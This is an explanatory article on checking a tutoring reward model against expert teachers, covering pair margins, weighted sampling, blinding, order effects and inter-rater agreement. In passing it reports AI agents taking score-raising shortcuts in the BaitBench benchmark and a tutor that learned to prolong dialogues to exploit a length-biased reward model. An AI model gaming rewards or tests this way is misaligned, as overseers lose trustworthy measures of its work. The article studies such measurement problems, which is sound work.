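One reason to still use high-margin pairs is that their labels are more reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a teacher has about a 95% chance of picking the better dialogue when the true scores differ by 3, but only a 55% chance when they differ by 0.2. A majority vote of three teachers raises the 95% to over 99%, but the 55% only to 57%. Developers could therefore spend three times as much on labeling close pairs and still get labels little better than chance.

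Noisy labels also limit how often any reward model can agree with teachers. On pairs that differ by 0.2, a reward model that always chose the better dialogue would agree with a single teacher only 55% of the time. PEARL's reward model agreed with the teachers on 69.3% of low-margin pairs, but it wasn't necessarily wrong about the other 30.7%, because the teachers' choice may have been close to arbitrary in some of them.

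Experts may also have no reason to prefer either reply when a pair is very close. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) gives examples from UltraFeedback, a large collection of chatbot replies scored by a language model. The pairs with the widest margins had one reply scored 9 or more and another scored 2 or less, while the narrowest had two replies with the same score, such as 7 and 7. Experts given many such narrow pairs would either declare many ties, which pairwise agreement can't count as right or wrong, or make choices they don't really believe in.

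Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, go further and argue that ordinary pairwise agreement gives close pairs too much weight. They start from the same Bradley–Terry formula, in which reversing a pair's outcome changes the logarithm of the outcome's probability by exactly the difference between the two true scores. If the difference is 0.2, the two outcomes are nearly equally likely, so a reversal is weak evidence about the judge. If the difference is 3, one outcome is about 20 times as likely as the other, and a judge that picks the less likely one has probably made a real mistake.

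To test the consequences, they simulated judges that all agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs but differed in which pairs they disagreed on. Judges that erred mainly on far-apart pairs recovered the overall ranking much less accurately than judges that erred mainly on close ones, a difference that pairwise agreement did not show.

They then tested six small language models on two sets of school texts. In one, teachers had compared excerpts and chosen which was easier for students to understand. In the other, human raters had scored students' essays. Models that chose the same text from a far-apart pair after the order was swapped usually also ranked the texts well. The correlation between this consistency and ranking quality was 0.90 for far-apart pairs but only 0.25 for the closest pairs. With just 12 combinations of model and text set, the 0.25 is very uncertain, but the 0.90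 is strong enough to take seriously.

A small set of high-margin pairs makes a good first test because it needs few expert labels and those labels are reliable. A reward model that fails it should not be used to train a tutor. Passing is less informative than failing, because a reward model rarely has to compare an excellent dialogue with a terrible one during reinforcement learning.

### Why training depends on close pairs

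In PEARL's training, the eight dialogues in a group come from the same tutor working on the same problem. In the fractions example, the tutor might begin all eight by asking what the denominators mean. In one, it might later ask the student to explain why 3/7 was wrong, while in another it might move on to the next problem a little early. The reward model has to rank these dialogues, and many of the differences between them will be small.

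The training algorithm can then magnify those differences. The scores in the earlier GRPO example ran from 0.1 to 0.9, and the best dialogue had an advantage of +1.6. Now suppose the eight scores are 0.54, 0.52, 0.52, 0.50, 0.50, 0.49, 0.47 and 0.46. They are ten times closer together, so their standard deviation is also ten times smaller, falling from 0.25 to 0.025. The best dialogue again has an advantage of +1.6 and the worst −1.6. A gap of 0.08 between the best and worst scores therefore affects the tutor's training as strongly as a gap of 0.8 did.

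If the gap is real, this does no harm. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. It shows that when the noise is larger than the true differences within a group, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the noise, and the model learns from random scoring errors. In an experiment with a learned Bradley–Terry reward, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the model's responses. With exact rewards, such as whether a final answer was correct, it made little difference.

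PEARL computes an advantage separately for each of its eight dimensions, so the problem could arise in any of them. Chang and colleagues also convert the rewards to discrete levels. That should turn some tiny differences into ties, though it could enlarge others that cross a boundary between levels.

The overall 82.0% may therefore be too optimistic as a guide to how well the reward model ranks dialogues during training. Suppose that 60% of the pairs within training groups had low margins, 30% medium and 10% high. This mix is an assumption for illustration. Combining it with PEARL's published agreement for each group gives

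0.60 × 69.3% + 0.30 × 76.5% + 0.10 × 94.3% = 74.0%

The reward model would agree with teachers on about 74% of such pairs. If the mix were 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high, agreement would be 71.6%. Developers can find the real mix just by running the tutor and scoring the dialogues, without asking any teachers.

The calculation also assumes that low-margin pairs from one tutor are as hard as the low-margin pairs in the sample, but they might be harder. Dialogues by different tutors can differ in obvious ways, such as length or tone, even when their total scores are close, and a reward model may use those differences to guess the teachers' choice. Dialogues by the same tutor have fewer such differences. The low-margin group could also include a wide range of score gaps, with same-tutor pairs mostly at the narrow end. It would be better to have teachers judge some pairs taken directly from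 training groups.

Brocai and Becker's argument suggests that mistakes on close pairs shouldn't matter much, because the dialogues are almost equally good. This is largely right for random mistakes. If the reward model favours the slightly worse dialogue in one group and the slightly better one in the next, the effects will tend to cancel over thousands of groups, although the mistakes still slow learning.

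Consistent mistakes don't cancel out. Brocai and Becker describe a judge that ranks texts of very different quality well but uses length to decide between texts of similar quality. They consider it much better than a judge with the opposite strengths, and they are right for ranking a varied set of texts. As a reward model, though, it would favour the longer dialogue in group after group, and the tutor would learn to prolong its dialogues. PEARL's tutor did something like this until Chang and colleagues penalised extra turns.

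When a reward model disagrees with teachers on close pairs, it is worth checking what the dialogues it preferred have in common. If it preferred the longer dialogue in about half of these cases, its mistakes may be mostly noise, but if it did so in 80%, the problem is serious even if overall agreement looks good.

### Selecting pairs on which judges disagree

Some researchers send people the cases that are hardest for automatic judges, rather than clear-cut ones. This uses experts' time where another opinion is most needed, but it also distorts the result.

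In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) checked two LLM judges against human labels. The benchmark gives AI agents data-analysis tasks containing a shortcut that raises the visible score without solving the real problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged whether an agent had taken the shortcut, and they agreed on 1,177 of 1,258 runs (93.6%). People then labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The researchers chose these runs to concentrate on difficult cases, especially ones on which the judges disagreed.

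After Prasad and colleagues removed cases that a person or a judge had called unclear, 25 remained. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of them, or 76%. This probably understates the judges' general accuracy, because the sample had a much higher share of hard cases than the full set of runs. The researchers therefore describe it as a targeted audit of disagreements, not an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

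The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25 cases. Their shared verdict matched the human label on 18 of these and differed from it on the other five. They gave opposite verdicts on the remaining two cases, and each matched the human label once. If the human labels are correct, five of each judge's six mistakes were shared, and an audit of only the cases where the judges disagreed would have missed all five.

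Selecting disagreements would affect a check of a tutoring reward model in much the same way. Suppose that the reward model and a second LLM judge each agree with teachers on 82% of random pairs, and that they differ from each other on 20% of pairs. Ignoring ties, exactly one of them must be right whenever they differ, so each is right on half of the disputed pairs. On the undisputed pairs, both are right 90% of the time, because

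0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 90% = 82%

A developer would report 50% agreement if they asked teachers only about disputed pairs, and 90% if they kept only undisputed pairs, perhaps to avoid unclear cases. Neither figure measures how well the reward model performs on ordinary pairs.

Disputed pairs are still useful for choosing between two reward models. When both models prefer the same dialogue, the teachers' verdict affects both models' agreement equally, so only disputed pairs can show which model agrees with the teachers more often. If the first model matches the teachers on 60 of 100 randomly chosen disputes, the second matches them on the other 40. Since disputes make up 20% of all pairs, the first model's overall agreement is then about 4 percentage points higher. This comparison takes 100 expert labels, whereas a random sample of all pairs would need about 500 to include as many disputes.

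Selecting pairs on which the teachers disagree creates a different problem. Suppose two teachers judge every pair, and a developer selects those on which they made opposite choices. The teachers' agreement on these pairs is 0% by construction. A reward model that picks either dialogue must agree with one teacher and disagree with the other, so its average agreement with them is 50%. Choosing at random would give the same result, so the model's higher agreement is not evidence that it predicts a teacher's choices better than another teacher would.

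*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found a subtler form of this effect in evaluations of LLM judges for software engineering. On summaries of computer code that human raters disputed, GPT-4-turbo seemed to do better than people at judging whether the content was adequate. The researchers then put a human rater in the judge's place and used only the other raters to decide which summaries were disputed. The human showed the same apparent advantage, so selecting disputed summaries could produce it even if the model had no special skill.

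Their remedy, where there are enough raters, is to use different people for selecting and measuring. In a set of 400 descriptions of code changes, each rated by six people, they used three raters to decide which items were disputed and compared the LLM judge with the other three. They repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the first three. Developers who want to study disputed tutoring dialogues could similarly have one group of teachers find them and another group label them again.

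### Sampling at known rates

Developers can divide the pairs into groups by margin, sample each group at a known rate, and weight the results by how common each group is. Setting the rates lets them include enough of the pairs they care about, which may be rare in a random sample, and the weighting corrects the overall figure for that selection.

Suppose the current tutor produces eight dialogues on each of 1,000 problems. Eight dialogues make 28 possible pairs, so the pool contains 28,000. Assume again that 60% have low margins, 30% medium and 10% high. Teachers label 100 randomly chosen pairs from each group, and the reward model agrees with them about as often as PEARL's did:

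| Margin | Pairs in the pool | Pairs labelled | Pairs that each label represents | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16,800 | 100 | 168 | 69 |
| Medium | 8,400 | 100 | 84 | 77 |
| High | 2,800 | 100 | 28 | 94 |

Simply counting agreements gives 240 out of 300, or 80%. But a low-margin label represents six times as many pairs as a high-margin one. The weighted figure is

(69 × 168 + 77 × 84 + 94 × 28) / 28,000 = 73.9%

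The weighting also keeps errors shared by the reward model and the grouping model from biasing the overall agreement rate. In the made-up example with identical errors, the reward model agreed with experts on 100% of the half of pairs with margins of 3 or more, and it would agree on 75% of the other half. Weighting the halves equally gives the correct overall rate of 87.5%. A poor grouping model makes the groups less informative, but it doesn't bias the overall rate as long as developers sample at random within each group.

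This only works if every group has some chance of selection. PEARL's first check included no low- or medium-margin pairs, so no weighting of its 100 labels could recover the agreement on a random sample. The disputed cases in the BaitBench audit have a similar problem, because the researchers concentrated on hard runs without setting fixed rates for choosing them. Developers who want extra disputed pairs can put them in a separate group, sample that group at a higher rate and give each pair a smaller weight.

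The overall figure is most precise when the number of labels in each group is proportional to the group's share of the pool multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected agreement. Equal numbers from each group are easy to organise but give a less precise figure. With the figures above, 300 labels would divide into roughly 195 low-margin pairs, 90 medium and 15 high. Most of the teachers' time should go to the close pairs that the first PEARL check left out, because agreement on high-margin pairs is already predictable and contributes little to the total. Fifteen high-margin pairs would be too few to find a rare but serious blunder, so a developer worried about those might reasonably label 50 and accept a slightly less precise total.

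## Blinding the experts and randomising the order

A well-chosen sample of pairs can still produce misleading labels. Teachers may favour a dialogue because they admire the company behind the tutor, or because it appeared on the left. Blinding means hiding from the experts which system produced each dialogue and how the reward model scored it, so that they judge only the teaching. Order randomisation means choosing by chance which dialogue comes first or appears on the left, so that neither tutor regularly benefits from its position.

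### What to hide, and from whom

| What to hide | From whom | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the tutors | Experts | Judging a tutor by its reputation |
| The reward model's scores | Experts | Following the score when a pair is close |
| The pair's margin group | Experts | Trying less hard, or declaring more ties, on pairs that a model found close |
| The study's hypothesis | Experts | Giving the researchers the result they seem to want |
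| Expert labels | Anyone tuning the reward model | Fitting the reward model to the test pairs |

Model comparisons routinely hide the models' names from the judges. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two language models, names the models only after the visitor has voted. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), an analysis of those votes, this stops people from judging a model by its reputation. In a tutoring study, a file name or a greeting where the tutor introduces itself can also reveal the model's name.

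Showing experts the reward model's scores would do the most damage, because it would inflate the agreement rate that the check is meant to measure. Suppose experts can't decide on 20% of pairs, and the reward model would normally match their eventual choice on half of those. If they instead choose the higher-scoring dialogue in each of these pairs, the model matches all of them. Overall agreement rises by 10 percentage points, even though the model hasn't improved.

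A teacher who knows that a pair is "low-margin" may choose carelessly, even though the label doesn't show which dialogue scored higher. Agreement on low-margin pairs would then look worse than it should. Mixing the groups in random order avoids this.

Developers can also spoil a held-out check without seeing any labels, by looking at the total too often. Suppose they try 20 versions of a rubric on the same 300 pairs, and each version's true agreement with teachers is 80%. Chance typically moves each result by about 2.3 points. If the versions made independent mistakes, the best of the 20 would look about 4 points better than it is. Real versions share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller but still spurious. It is safer for someone outside the tuning team to keep the labels and run the comparison once. If teachers settle their disagreements by discussion, as they did in PEARL's later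 check, whoever chairs the discussion shouldn't know the scores either.

### A blind comparison of human and AI tutors

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with teaching experience to compare human tutors with an AI tutor on 210 mathematics word problems. The human dialogues came from MathDial, in which people with teaching experience tutored a simulated student by text. The AI dialogues came from MWPTutor, a GPT-4-based system with extra controls to stop it giving wrong feedback. For each problem, both tutors worked with the same student model, which started from the same wrong solution.

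The team cut every dialogue to five turns, mainly because long ones took annotators too much time. The cut also removed a clue to which dialogue came from the AI tutor, since its full conversation was longer in 135 of the 210 pairs.

They hired 35 annotators through Prolific and divided the problems into seven batches of 30. Five annotators judged each batch, which took them 45 to 60 minutes. They randomised the order of the pairs and which dialogue appeared on the left. For each pair, annotators read the problem and both dialogues, then answered four questions, one each on conciseness, engagement, empathy and scaffolding (helping students to solve the problem themselves). Annotators could choose the left dialogue, the right one or "Both are Equal", but were asked to use the last option sparingly. They were also asked to judge the tutor's turns rather than the student's, and were not told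 that any of the tutors or students were AI.

The AI tutor won a larger share of the votes than the human tutors on all four qualities. It led by 13 percentage points on empathy, 11 on both conciseness and scaffolding, and 5 on engagement, though chance could explain the lead on engagement.

That lead may be smaller partly because the annotators couldn't see the student's original wrong solution. When the AI tutor built on the correct part of that solution, annotators clearly preferred its engagement, but when it started the problem afresh, they preferred the human tutor's. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that starting afresh looked like ignoring the student, because annotators couldn't tell that the solution contained nothing to build on. A blinded comparison should therefore hide the tutor's name but still show annotators the evidence they need to judge its decisions.

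Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech's *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, presented at the Educational Data Mining conference in 2025, describes a smaller blind study of written feedback. The researchers trained a small model on teaching assistants' choices between pieces of feedback in a university probability course. Ten current or former course staff then compared its feedback with GPT-4o's on student answers the trained model hadn't seen. The researchers randomised the presentation and didn't tell the staff which models they were comparing, how many there were or anything else about the method. The staff preferred the trained model's feedback 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%, and judged neither suitable in the other 3%.

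### When the text gives the source away

Hiding tutors' names doesn't hide their writing style. In the study of human and AI tutors, the humans typed without a spellchecker, and their turns contained typos, missing capitals and grammatical mistakes. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues think these errors may have made the human tutors seem less engaging. Some annotators may also have used them to identify the human tutor. The annotators were never asked to guess which tutor was human, so nobody knows how many could have guessed correctly.

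The course staff in Woodrow and colleagues' study also noticed differences, describing the trained model's feedback as more specific but sometimes wordy or awkward, and GPT-4o's as concise but sometimes generic. They rated the two about equally natural, so neither stood out as machine-written. But some staff may have seen both styles before, because teaching assistants on the course had been choosing between feedback from the same two sources while grading.

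Experts can form an opinion of a tutor even when its name is hidden. If one tutor opens most replies with "Great question!" and puts every fraction in bold, an expert will recognise it after a few pairs and may start judging the tutor rather than the dialogue.

Superficial features can also sway people who don't recognise the source of a reply. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* describes comparisons of pupils' work by teachers and language models. All the large disagreements came from human error, mostly handwriting bias. This is a provider's account of its own service, but teachers could plausibly react to typos in the same way. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, people tended to prefer longer replies when the difference in length was moderate and shorter ones when it was very large.

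**Normalising the format** is the easiest remedy. Developers can show all dialogues in one font, remove bold type and emoji, and correct capital letters. But layout is sometimes part of the teaching, for example when a tutor lines up the twelfths in 8/12 + 3/12 so that the student can see what to add. Asking a language model to rewrite both dialogues in a uniform style would hide more, but it could also turn a clumsy question into a good one. The reward model should score the same cleaned-up text that the experts read. Any large change in its scores after cleaning is worth reporting, because the reward model will score the original text in training.

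**Matching pairs by length** removes another clue. Developers could, for example, keep only pairs in which one dialogue is at most 25% longer than the other. But with only these pairs, they couldn't tell whether the reward model overrates long dialogues, as PEARL's did. It makes more sense to keep pairs of all lengths in the main sample and report agreement on the matched pairs separately.

**Asking experts to guess the source** measures how well the blinding worked. Chang and colleagues used this kind of test on their simulated students, though not on their tutors. They took 1,000 real tutoring contexts, had three simulators write the student's next reply, and asked blinded experts whether each reply was real or simulated. The experts were right 61.8% of the time for PEARL's simulator and 65.3% for the easiest one to spot. If we assume that experts recognise some replies for certain and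 toss a coin on the rest, then

share recognised = 2 × accuracy − 1

so they recognised about 24% of replies for PEARL's simulator and 31% for the easiest one. A tutoring study could report the same figure for pairs of dialogues by different tutors.

Experts should guess the source of each dialogue only after giving all their preferences, because an expert who has to guess will start looking for clues. A teacher who prefers one dialogue may guess that it came from the newer tutor because it was better, and will often be right. Correct guesses therefore don't prove that recognition influenced the preferences. Asking experts to explain each guess helps, since "it kept using the same opening" suggests recognition and "it taught better" doesn't.

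A more direct test is to change a superficial feature and see whether the verdict changes. Research Matters (2022), a journal from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, describes experiments of this kind with exam scripts. One finding was that examiners comparing scripts regarded blank answers as worse than wrong ones. For tutoring, one group of teachers could compare a pair with the typos left in, and another group could compare the same pair with the typos corrected. This needs twice as many labels, so it suits a small sample better than the whole check.

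Pairs from the same training group don't have this reputation problem, because the same tutor produced both dialogues. That is another reason to include some, although length and polish can still sway the experts.

### Order effects in people and language models

People comparing short texts seem to have little preference for either position. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used replies in random order, and people chose the second one almost exactly 50% of the time. *Cheems* also found no significant preference for either position among its human annotators. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual study, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

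The order in which a teacher reads two whole tutoring dialogues may affect which one they prefer, because they have to remember the first while reading the second, so it is safer to randomise the order.

LLM judges are much more sensitive to order. Here is how often swapping the two texts mattered in several recent tests:

- In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge, when judges had to pick a winner.
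- *LLMAdBench* (2026), on replies containing advertising, found an average inconsistency of 31.4% across eight judges. The most stable judge still reached 24.4%.
- In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

The AI judges that Pal Chowdhury and colleagues used alongside their annotators did somewhat better. Swapping the order of the two dialogues changed the verdict on 12% to 25% of the 210 pairs, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. The researchers counted these reversals as ties because none of the judges ever chose "Both are Equal". The LLM judges in *PATS* almost never chose it either.

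The direction of the bias also varies. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, LLM judges chose whichever text came first in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second for 4.2%. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever text came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. Developers therefore can't correct an unfamiliar judge by assuming it favours the first text.

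Position bias probably affects close pairs most. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that the bias was more noticeable when two models performed similarly, and could almost disappear when one was much better. The models in that study are old, but the pattern matches how other errors affect close pairs.

A reward model like PEARL's scores each dialogue separately, so the order of the dialogues doesn't affect it. But when developers use a language model to compare two dialogues directly, whether to select pairs or as an alternative to the reward model, the order can distort the measured agreement with experts. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), moving the reply that people had chosen from first to second place raised LLM judges' agreement with people from 63.0% to 69.3%. A developer whose data file always lists the experts' choice in the same position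 could get a wrong figure without noticing.

Scoring dialogues separately doesn't remove every order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering a rubric's criteria changed LLM judges' scores enough to affect which response ranked highest.

### What randomisation recovers

Suppose teachers compare a stronger tutor with a weaker one on 100 pairs of dialogues, and would choose the stronger tutor's dialogue in 60 if position had no effect. Suppose also that being shown first raises a tutor's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and being shown second lowers it by 10.

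| Position of the stronger tutor | Verdicts that switch to it | Verdicts that switch away from it | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 10 | 0 | 70% |
| Always second | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Random (average result) | 5 | 5 | 60% |

The stronger tutor's measured win rate is 70% if it always comes first and 50% if it always comes second, which makes the two tutors look equal. Randomising the order gives the correct 60% on average because the switches cancel out. If the tutors were equally good, a fixed order would give the first tutor a 60% win rate and an apparent lead of 20 points.

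The individual labels are no better, however. Even with random order, position still determines ten of the 100 verdicts. This matters for a reward model, because pairwise agreement depends on each label rather than on the total. Suppose the reward model matches 85% of the choices that teachers would make without any position effect, and its mistakes are unrelated to the switches. Its measured agreement is then

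0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 15% = 78%

Randomisation gives the right answer about which tutor is better but makes the reward model look 7 points worse than it is.

Developers can estimate the position effect by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model, as *DIAL* (2026) does for LLM judges:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + a × b)

Here a is +1 when A comes first and −1 when B does, and b is the judge's preference for the first position. With b = 0.4 and a true difference of 0.4, A wins about 69% of the time when it is first and 50% when it is second, close to the figures in the table. Leaving out b makes a judge look less able to tell good texts from bad. In a simulation in *OSCAR* (2026), increasing the position effect from 0 to 4 reduced a judge's estimated sensitivity to quality from 1 to 0.08, although its true sensitivity stayed the same. Including the position effect brought the estimate back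 to 1. This correction can't identify which individual labels were wrong.

### Ways to set the order

**A coin toss for each pair** is the simplest method, but the tosses may not come out even. In 100 tosses, the stronger tutor could easily be first 60 times. In the example above, about six verdicts would then switch to it and four away from it, making the win rate 62% instead of 60%. Randomising each comparison independently also keeps judges from associating a model with one side, a reason given in *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators. If the sides were fixed, a teacher who worked out that the left-hand tutor was the chatty one would know it for the rest of the study, which would partly undo the blinding.

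**Exact counterbalancing** puts each tutor first in exactly half the pairs and shuffles the sequence so that experts can't predict it. This removes the 2-point error, and developers can also balance within each margin group and for each teacher. When both dialogues in a pair are by the same tutor, a program can put the one the reward model scored higher first in half of those pairs. Otherwise the higher-scoring dialogue might come first more often by chance, and a position effect would then raise agreement. For LLM judges, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that random shuffling was enough if the aim was only to improve the correlation with human ratings. The difference between exact counterbalancing and random shuffling matters more with a few hundred expert labels.

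**Showing each pair in both orders** is the only one of these methods that shows which verdicts depend on position. It takes little effort with an LLM judge and should be standard for one. With teachers it doubles the work, and a teacher who remembers the pair may repeat the earlier choice. Repeating a random tenth of the pairs, as *PARIKSHA* did, adds much less work and still measures how consistent the teachers are.

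When two teachers judge every pair, as in PEARL's later check, developers can give them opposite orders without collecting more judgments. Every dialogue then comes first exactly once, so differences in quality cancel out. If teachers choose the first dialogue in 330 of 600 judgments, or 55%, the 5 points above 50% can only come from position or chance. A disagreement on a single pair is harder to interpret, because the two teachers may have different views of good teaching.

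When a pair is judged in both orders, the two verdicts don't count as two independent pairs. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, combines them into one outcome because counting them separately would double the apparent sample size.

A study that began with a fixed order can sometimes be corrected using later ratings made in random order. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers rated language models' answers to tasks from their jobs. The first 12,640 ratings used a fixed order and the next 48,205 used a random one. The relationship between a task's length and the models' success was about 50% steeper in the fixed-order ratings, although the two groups of ratings may have differed in other ways too. The researchers used the random-order ratings to help estimate the effect of position, then adjusted the earlier ratings. If they had kept the fixed order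 throughout, they couldn't have separated the effect of an answer's quality from the effect of its position on the screen.

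## Measuring agreement between experts and with the reward model

Blinding and random order remove some errors from the labels, but two experienced teachers who read the same pair carefully will still sometimes choose different dialogues. The more often they disagree, the less closely a reward model can match their choices. If the model agreed with the teachers on 75% of pairs, that would be disappointing if the teachers nearly always agreed with each other, but about as good as possible if they agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

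### How often experts agree

Suppose two teachers compare an old tutor with a new one on 100 pairs of dialogues:

| | Teacher 2 prefers the new tutor | Teacher 2 prefers the old tutor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 prefers the new tutor | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Teacher 1 prefers the old tutor | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

They make the same choice on 45 + 28 = 73 pairs, so their raw agreement is 73%. Two people choosing at random would also agree on some pairs, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

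κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the two teachers chose independently, each at their own overall rate. Teacher 1 prefers the new tutor 60% of the time and Teacher 2 prefers it 57% of the time, so p_e is 0.60 × 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.43 = 0.514. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two judges.

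Kappa can be misleading when one option is much more popular than the other. Suppose the new tutor is far better, and both teachers choose it on 70 of 100 pairs and the old one on 3. They disagree on the other 27, where one teacher chooses the new tutor on 14 and the other chooses it on 13. Raw agreement is still 73%, but chance agreement rises to 72.4% and kappa falls to 0.02. If the developer records each choice as "left" or "right", with the order randomised, chance agreement drops to about 50% and kappa rises to about 0.46, although the teachers' choices are the same.

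*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) had two people check an LLM judge's scores for tutoring chats, and used Gwet's AC1 because it is less sensitive to lopsided labels. In the example with the far better tutor, AC1 is 0.63. Raw agreement avoids the problem and is on the same scale as the reward model's pairwise agreement, so it makes sense to report it first, followed by kappa and an explanation of how the choices were recorded.

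*PATS*, a study of tutoring adapted to students' personalities, recruited 120 educators through Prolific to compare 200 pairs of dialogues, with at least three educators per pair. Their agreement was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14 for comparisons with one simpler tutor and 0.16 for comparisons with the other. If choices were evenly split and nobody declared a tie, a kappa of 0.15 would mean that two educators agreed on only about 57% of pairs. Some of the educators weren't reading carefully. A few dialogues contained hidden messages telling them which option to pick, and only 42% passed this check.

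With the failed cases left out, the educators still favoured the adaptive tutor, which had a win rate of 54.7% against one simpler tutor and 54.3% against the other, counting a tie as half a win. Those leads are unlikely to be due to chance. But, as with position effects, a sound average doesn't mean the individual labels are reliable enough to check a reward model.

The *PATS* team then recruited four expert teachers for a smaller, more detailed study. The study had 40 pairs, 20 for each simpler tutor, and three teachers answered five questions about each pair. The teachers favoured the adaptive tutor, but *PATS* reports no agreement figure for them, so it's unclear how much more reliable their labels were.

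Three LLM judges also compared the dialogues in both orders, and a verdict counted as a tie if it changed with the order. When the researchers treated each order as a separate judge, Fleiss' kappa was between 0.35 and 0.41. Agreement was higher among the models than among the online educators, but some of it could come from shared mistakes.

Agreement between people also depends on which pairs they judge. Petukhova and Kochmar's four annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 on the 86 pairs they all judged. They agreed perfectly on the 22 pairs whose preliminary scores clearly differed, but kappa was 0.62 on the 64 pairs with closer scores. So developers should measure agreement between teachers on the same mix of pairs they use to test the reward model.

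If it is too expensive to have several teachers judge every pair, they can all judge some of the pairs and divide the rest. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), each annotator compared 15 pairs of tutor replies that everyone saw and nine that nobody else saw. Fleiss' kappa on the shared pairs was 0.55, but 15 pairs are too few for a precise estimate. In a check with 300 pairs, two teachers could both judge the same 100 and divide the other 200.

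### The ceiling set by expert disagreement

Suppose that each pair has an underlying label, the dialogue that most experienced teachers would choose. Each expert matches that label with probability a, and their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both match the label or both miss it:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two experts agree on 73% of pairs, a is (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 0.84. A perfect reward model would always choose the underlying label, so it would agree with a single expert on about 84% of pairs and appear wrong on the other 16%, where the expert missed the label.

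The same reasoning helps interpret a lower score. Suppose a reward model agrees with one of these experts on 75% of pairs, and its errors are independent of the expert's. If it matches the underlying label on a share r of pairs, then 0.84r + 0.16(1 − r) = 0.75, so r is about 87%.

But 84% may be too high a ceiling, because the formula assumes that experts are equally reliable on every pair. Suppose the better dialogue is obvious in 46% of pairs, and experts effectively choose at random on the other 54%. They would still agree with each other on 73% of pairs, but a perfect reward model would agree with an individual expert on only 73%. For most real sets of pairs, the ceiling should be between 73% and 84%.

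Difficulty varies a lot in practice. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five gave the same label on only about a quarter of the turns. An LLM judge matched the most common label more often on turns where the people agreed more closely.

A reward model can also score above the ceiling if it shares the experts' mistakes. If an expert and the reward model both overrate cheerful tutors, they will agree on some pairs where both are wrong. A surprisingly high score is therefore a reason to look for a shared bias.

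Combining several experts' votes raises the ceiling. With independent errors and a = 0.84, a majority of three would match the underlying label on about 93% of pairs, up from 84% for one expert. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) has an example from outside tutoring, in which four people and an LLM judge rated 168 images. Kappa averaged 0.53 between pairs of people. The judge's kappa was 0.53 to 0.58 with each person, but 0.73 with their majority.

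*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) reports a similar difference for mathematics tutoring. Its three annotators had an average kappa of 0.51 with one another on coherent dialogues and 0.55 on borderline ones, while four LLM judges had kappas of 0.74 to 0.91 with the annotators' majority. The judges' much higher kappas don't show that they were more reliable than the annotators, because a majority is easier to match than another individual.

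*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) makes the comparison fairer by leaving out one annotator at a time and checking whether the LLM or that annotator better matches the others. The result estimates how likely the LLM's labels are to be at least as good as those of a randomly chosen annotator. A developer who has three or more teachers judge each pair could test a reward model the same way.

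### What discussion does to the labels

When only two experts judge each pair, no majority can settle a disagreement, so they may discuss it. In the example with 73% agreement and independent errors, both experts match the underlying label on about 70% of pairs and both miss it on about 3%. They would discuss only the remaining 27%, where they disagree.

If every discussion ends with the experts choosing the better dialogue, the final labels are right on about 97% of pairs. If three-quarters of discussions do, the labels are right on 91%. But if the more confident expert always wins and is right only half the time, they are right on 84%, the same as for one expert working alone. The highest agreement a perfect reward model could reach with the final labels therefore depends on how often discussions lead to the better dialogue, which can't be determined from those labels.

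After the discussion, the experts necessarily agree on every pair, so developers need to keep the original choices to estimate how much the experts disagreed. Chang and colleagues don't report how often PEARL's two teachers agreed before their discussions. Without that figure, it's hard to tell whether PEARL's 82% is close to the highest agreement we could expect or well below it.

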